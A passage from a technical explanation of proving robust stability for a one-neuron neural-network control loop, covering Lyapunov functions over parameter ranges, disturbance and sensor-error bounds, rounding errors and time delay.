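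In the one-neuron loop, 0 remains an equilibrium for every a, and V = x² decreases from every non-zero start between −1.7 and 1.7 for all a up to 1.1. Because the same V works for every value in that range, the proof also covers a growth rate that changes over time within it. Separate Lyapunov functions for separate values would not prove this, since switching between two stable loops can produce an unstable one.

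### Disturbances and sensor error

A disturbance w that varies with time, such as wind, enters the conditions as another input with a bound. With V = x² and w added to the one-neuron loop,

V' = 2x(x − 2 tanh(x) + w).

This is negative for every permitted w if the bound on |w| is smaller than 2 tanh(|x|) − |x|. For a bound of 0.1, this condition gives the same guarantee as the embedding system: from any start between about −1.79 and 1.79, the state approaches [−0.1007, 0.1007] but need not settle. Since 2 tanh(x) − x never exceeds 0.533 for positive x, a constant disturbance of 0.54 would drive the state from 0 to infinity, so no such guarantee can be proved for a bound that large.

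If the sensor measurement may be off by e, with |e| at most 0.05, the input is u = −2 tanh(x + e). The controller's Lipschitz constant is 2, so the error can be treated as a disturbance of up to 0.1 and the result above reused. Keeping e inside the tanh gives a larger region, because the controller responds less to errors where tanh is flatter. Every start between −1.90 and 1.90 then leads to about the same small interval.

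The same method can handle rounding in the deployed controller. A proof that tolerates disturbances of 0.1 also covers any smaller rounding error in u, and for an ordinary small controller the error is many orders of magnitude smaller. But the error still needs a proven bound, because a network can perform normally and still have large rounding errors, as the networks Murray altered show.

Intervals for the parameters do not help if the equations have the wrong form. Suppose the controller responds to the state as it was a short time τ ago:

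x'(t) = x(t) − 2 tanh(x(t − τ)).

The equilibria are the same as before, but 0 becomes unstable once τ exceeds about 0.605. No choice of interval for the growth rate a would reveal this. A disturbance bound could account for the delay if it is at least as large as the change in the controller's output over a time τ. Someone has to justify the bound with measurements of the physical system, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real disturbance exceeds it.
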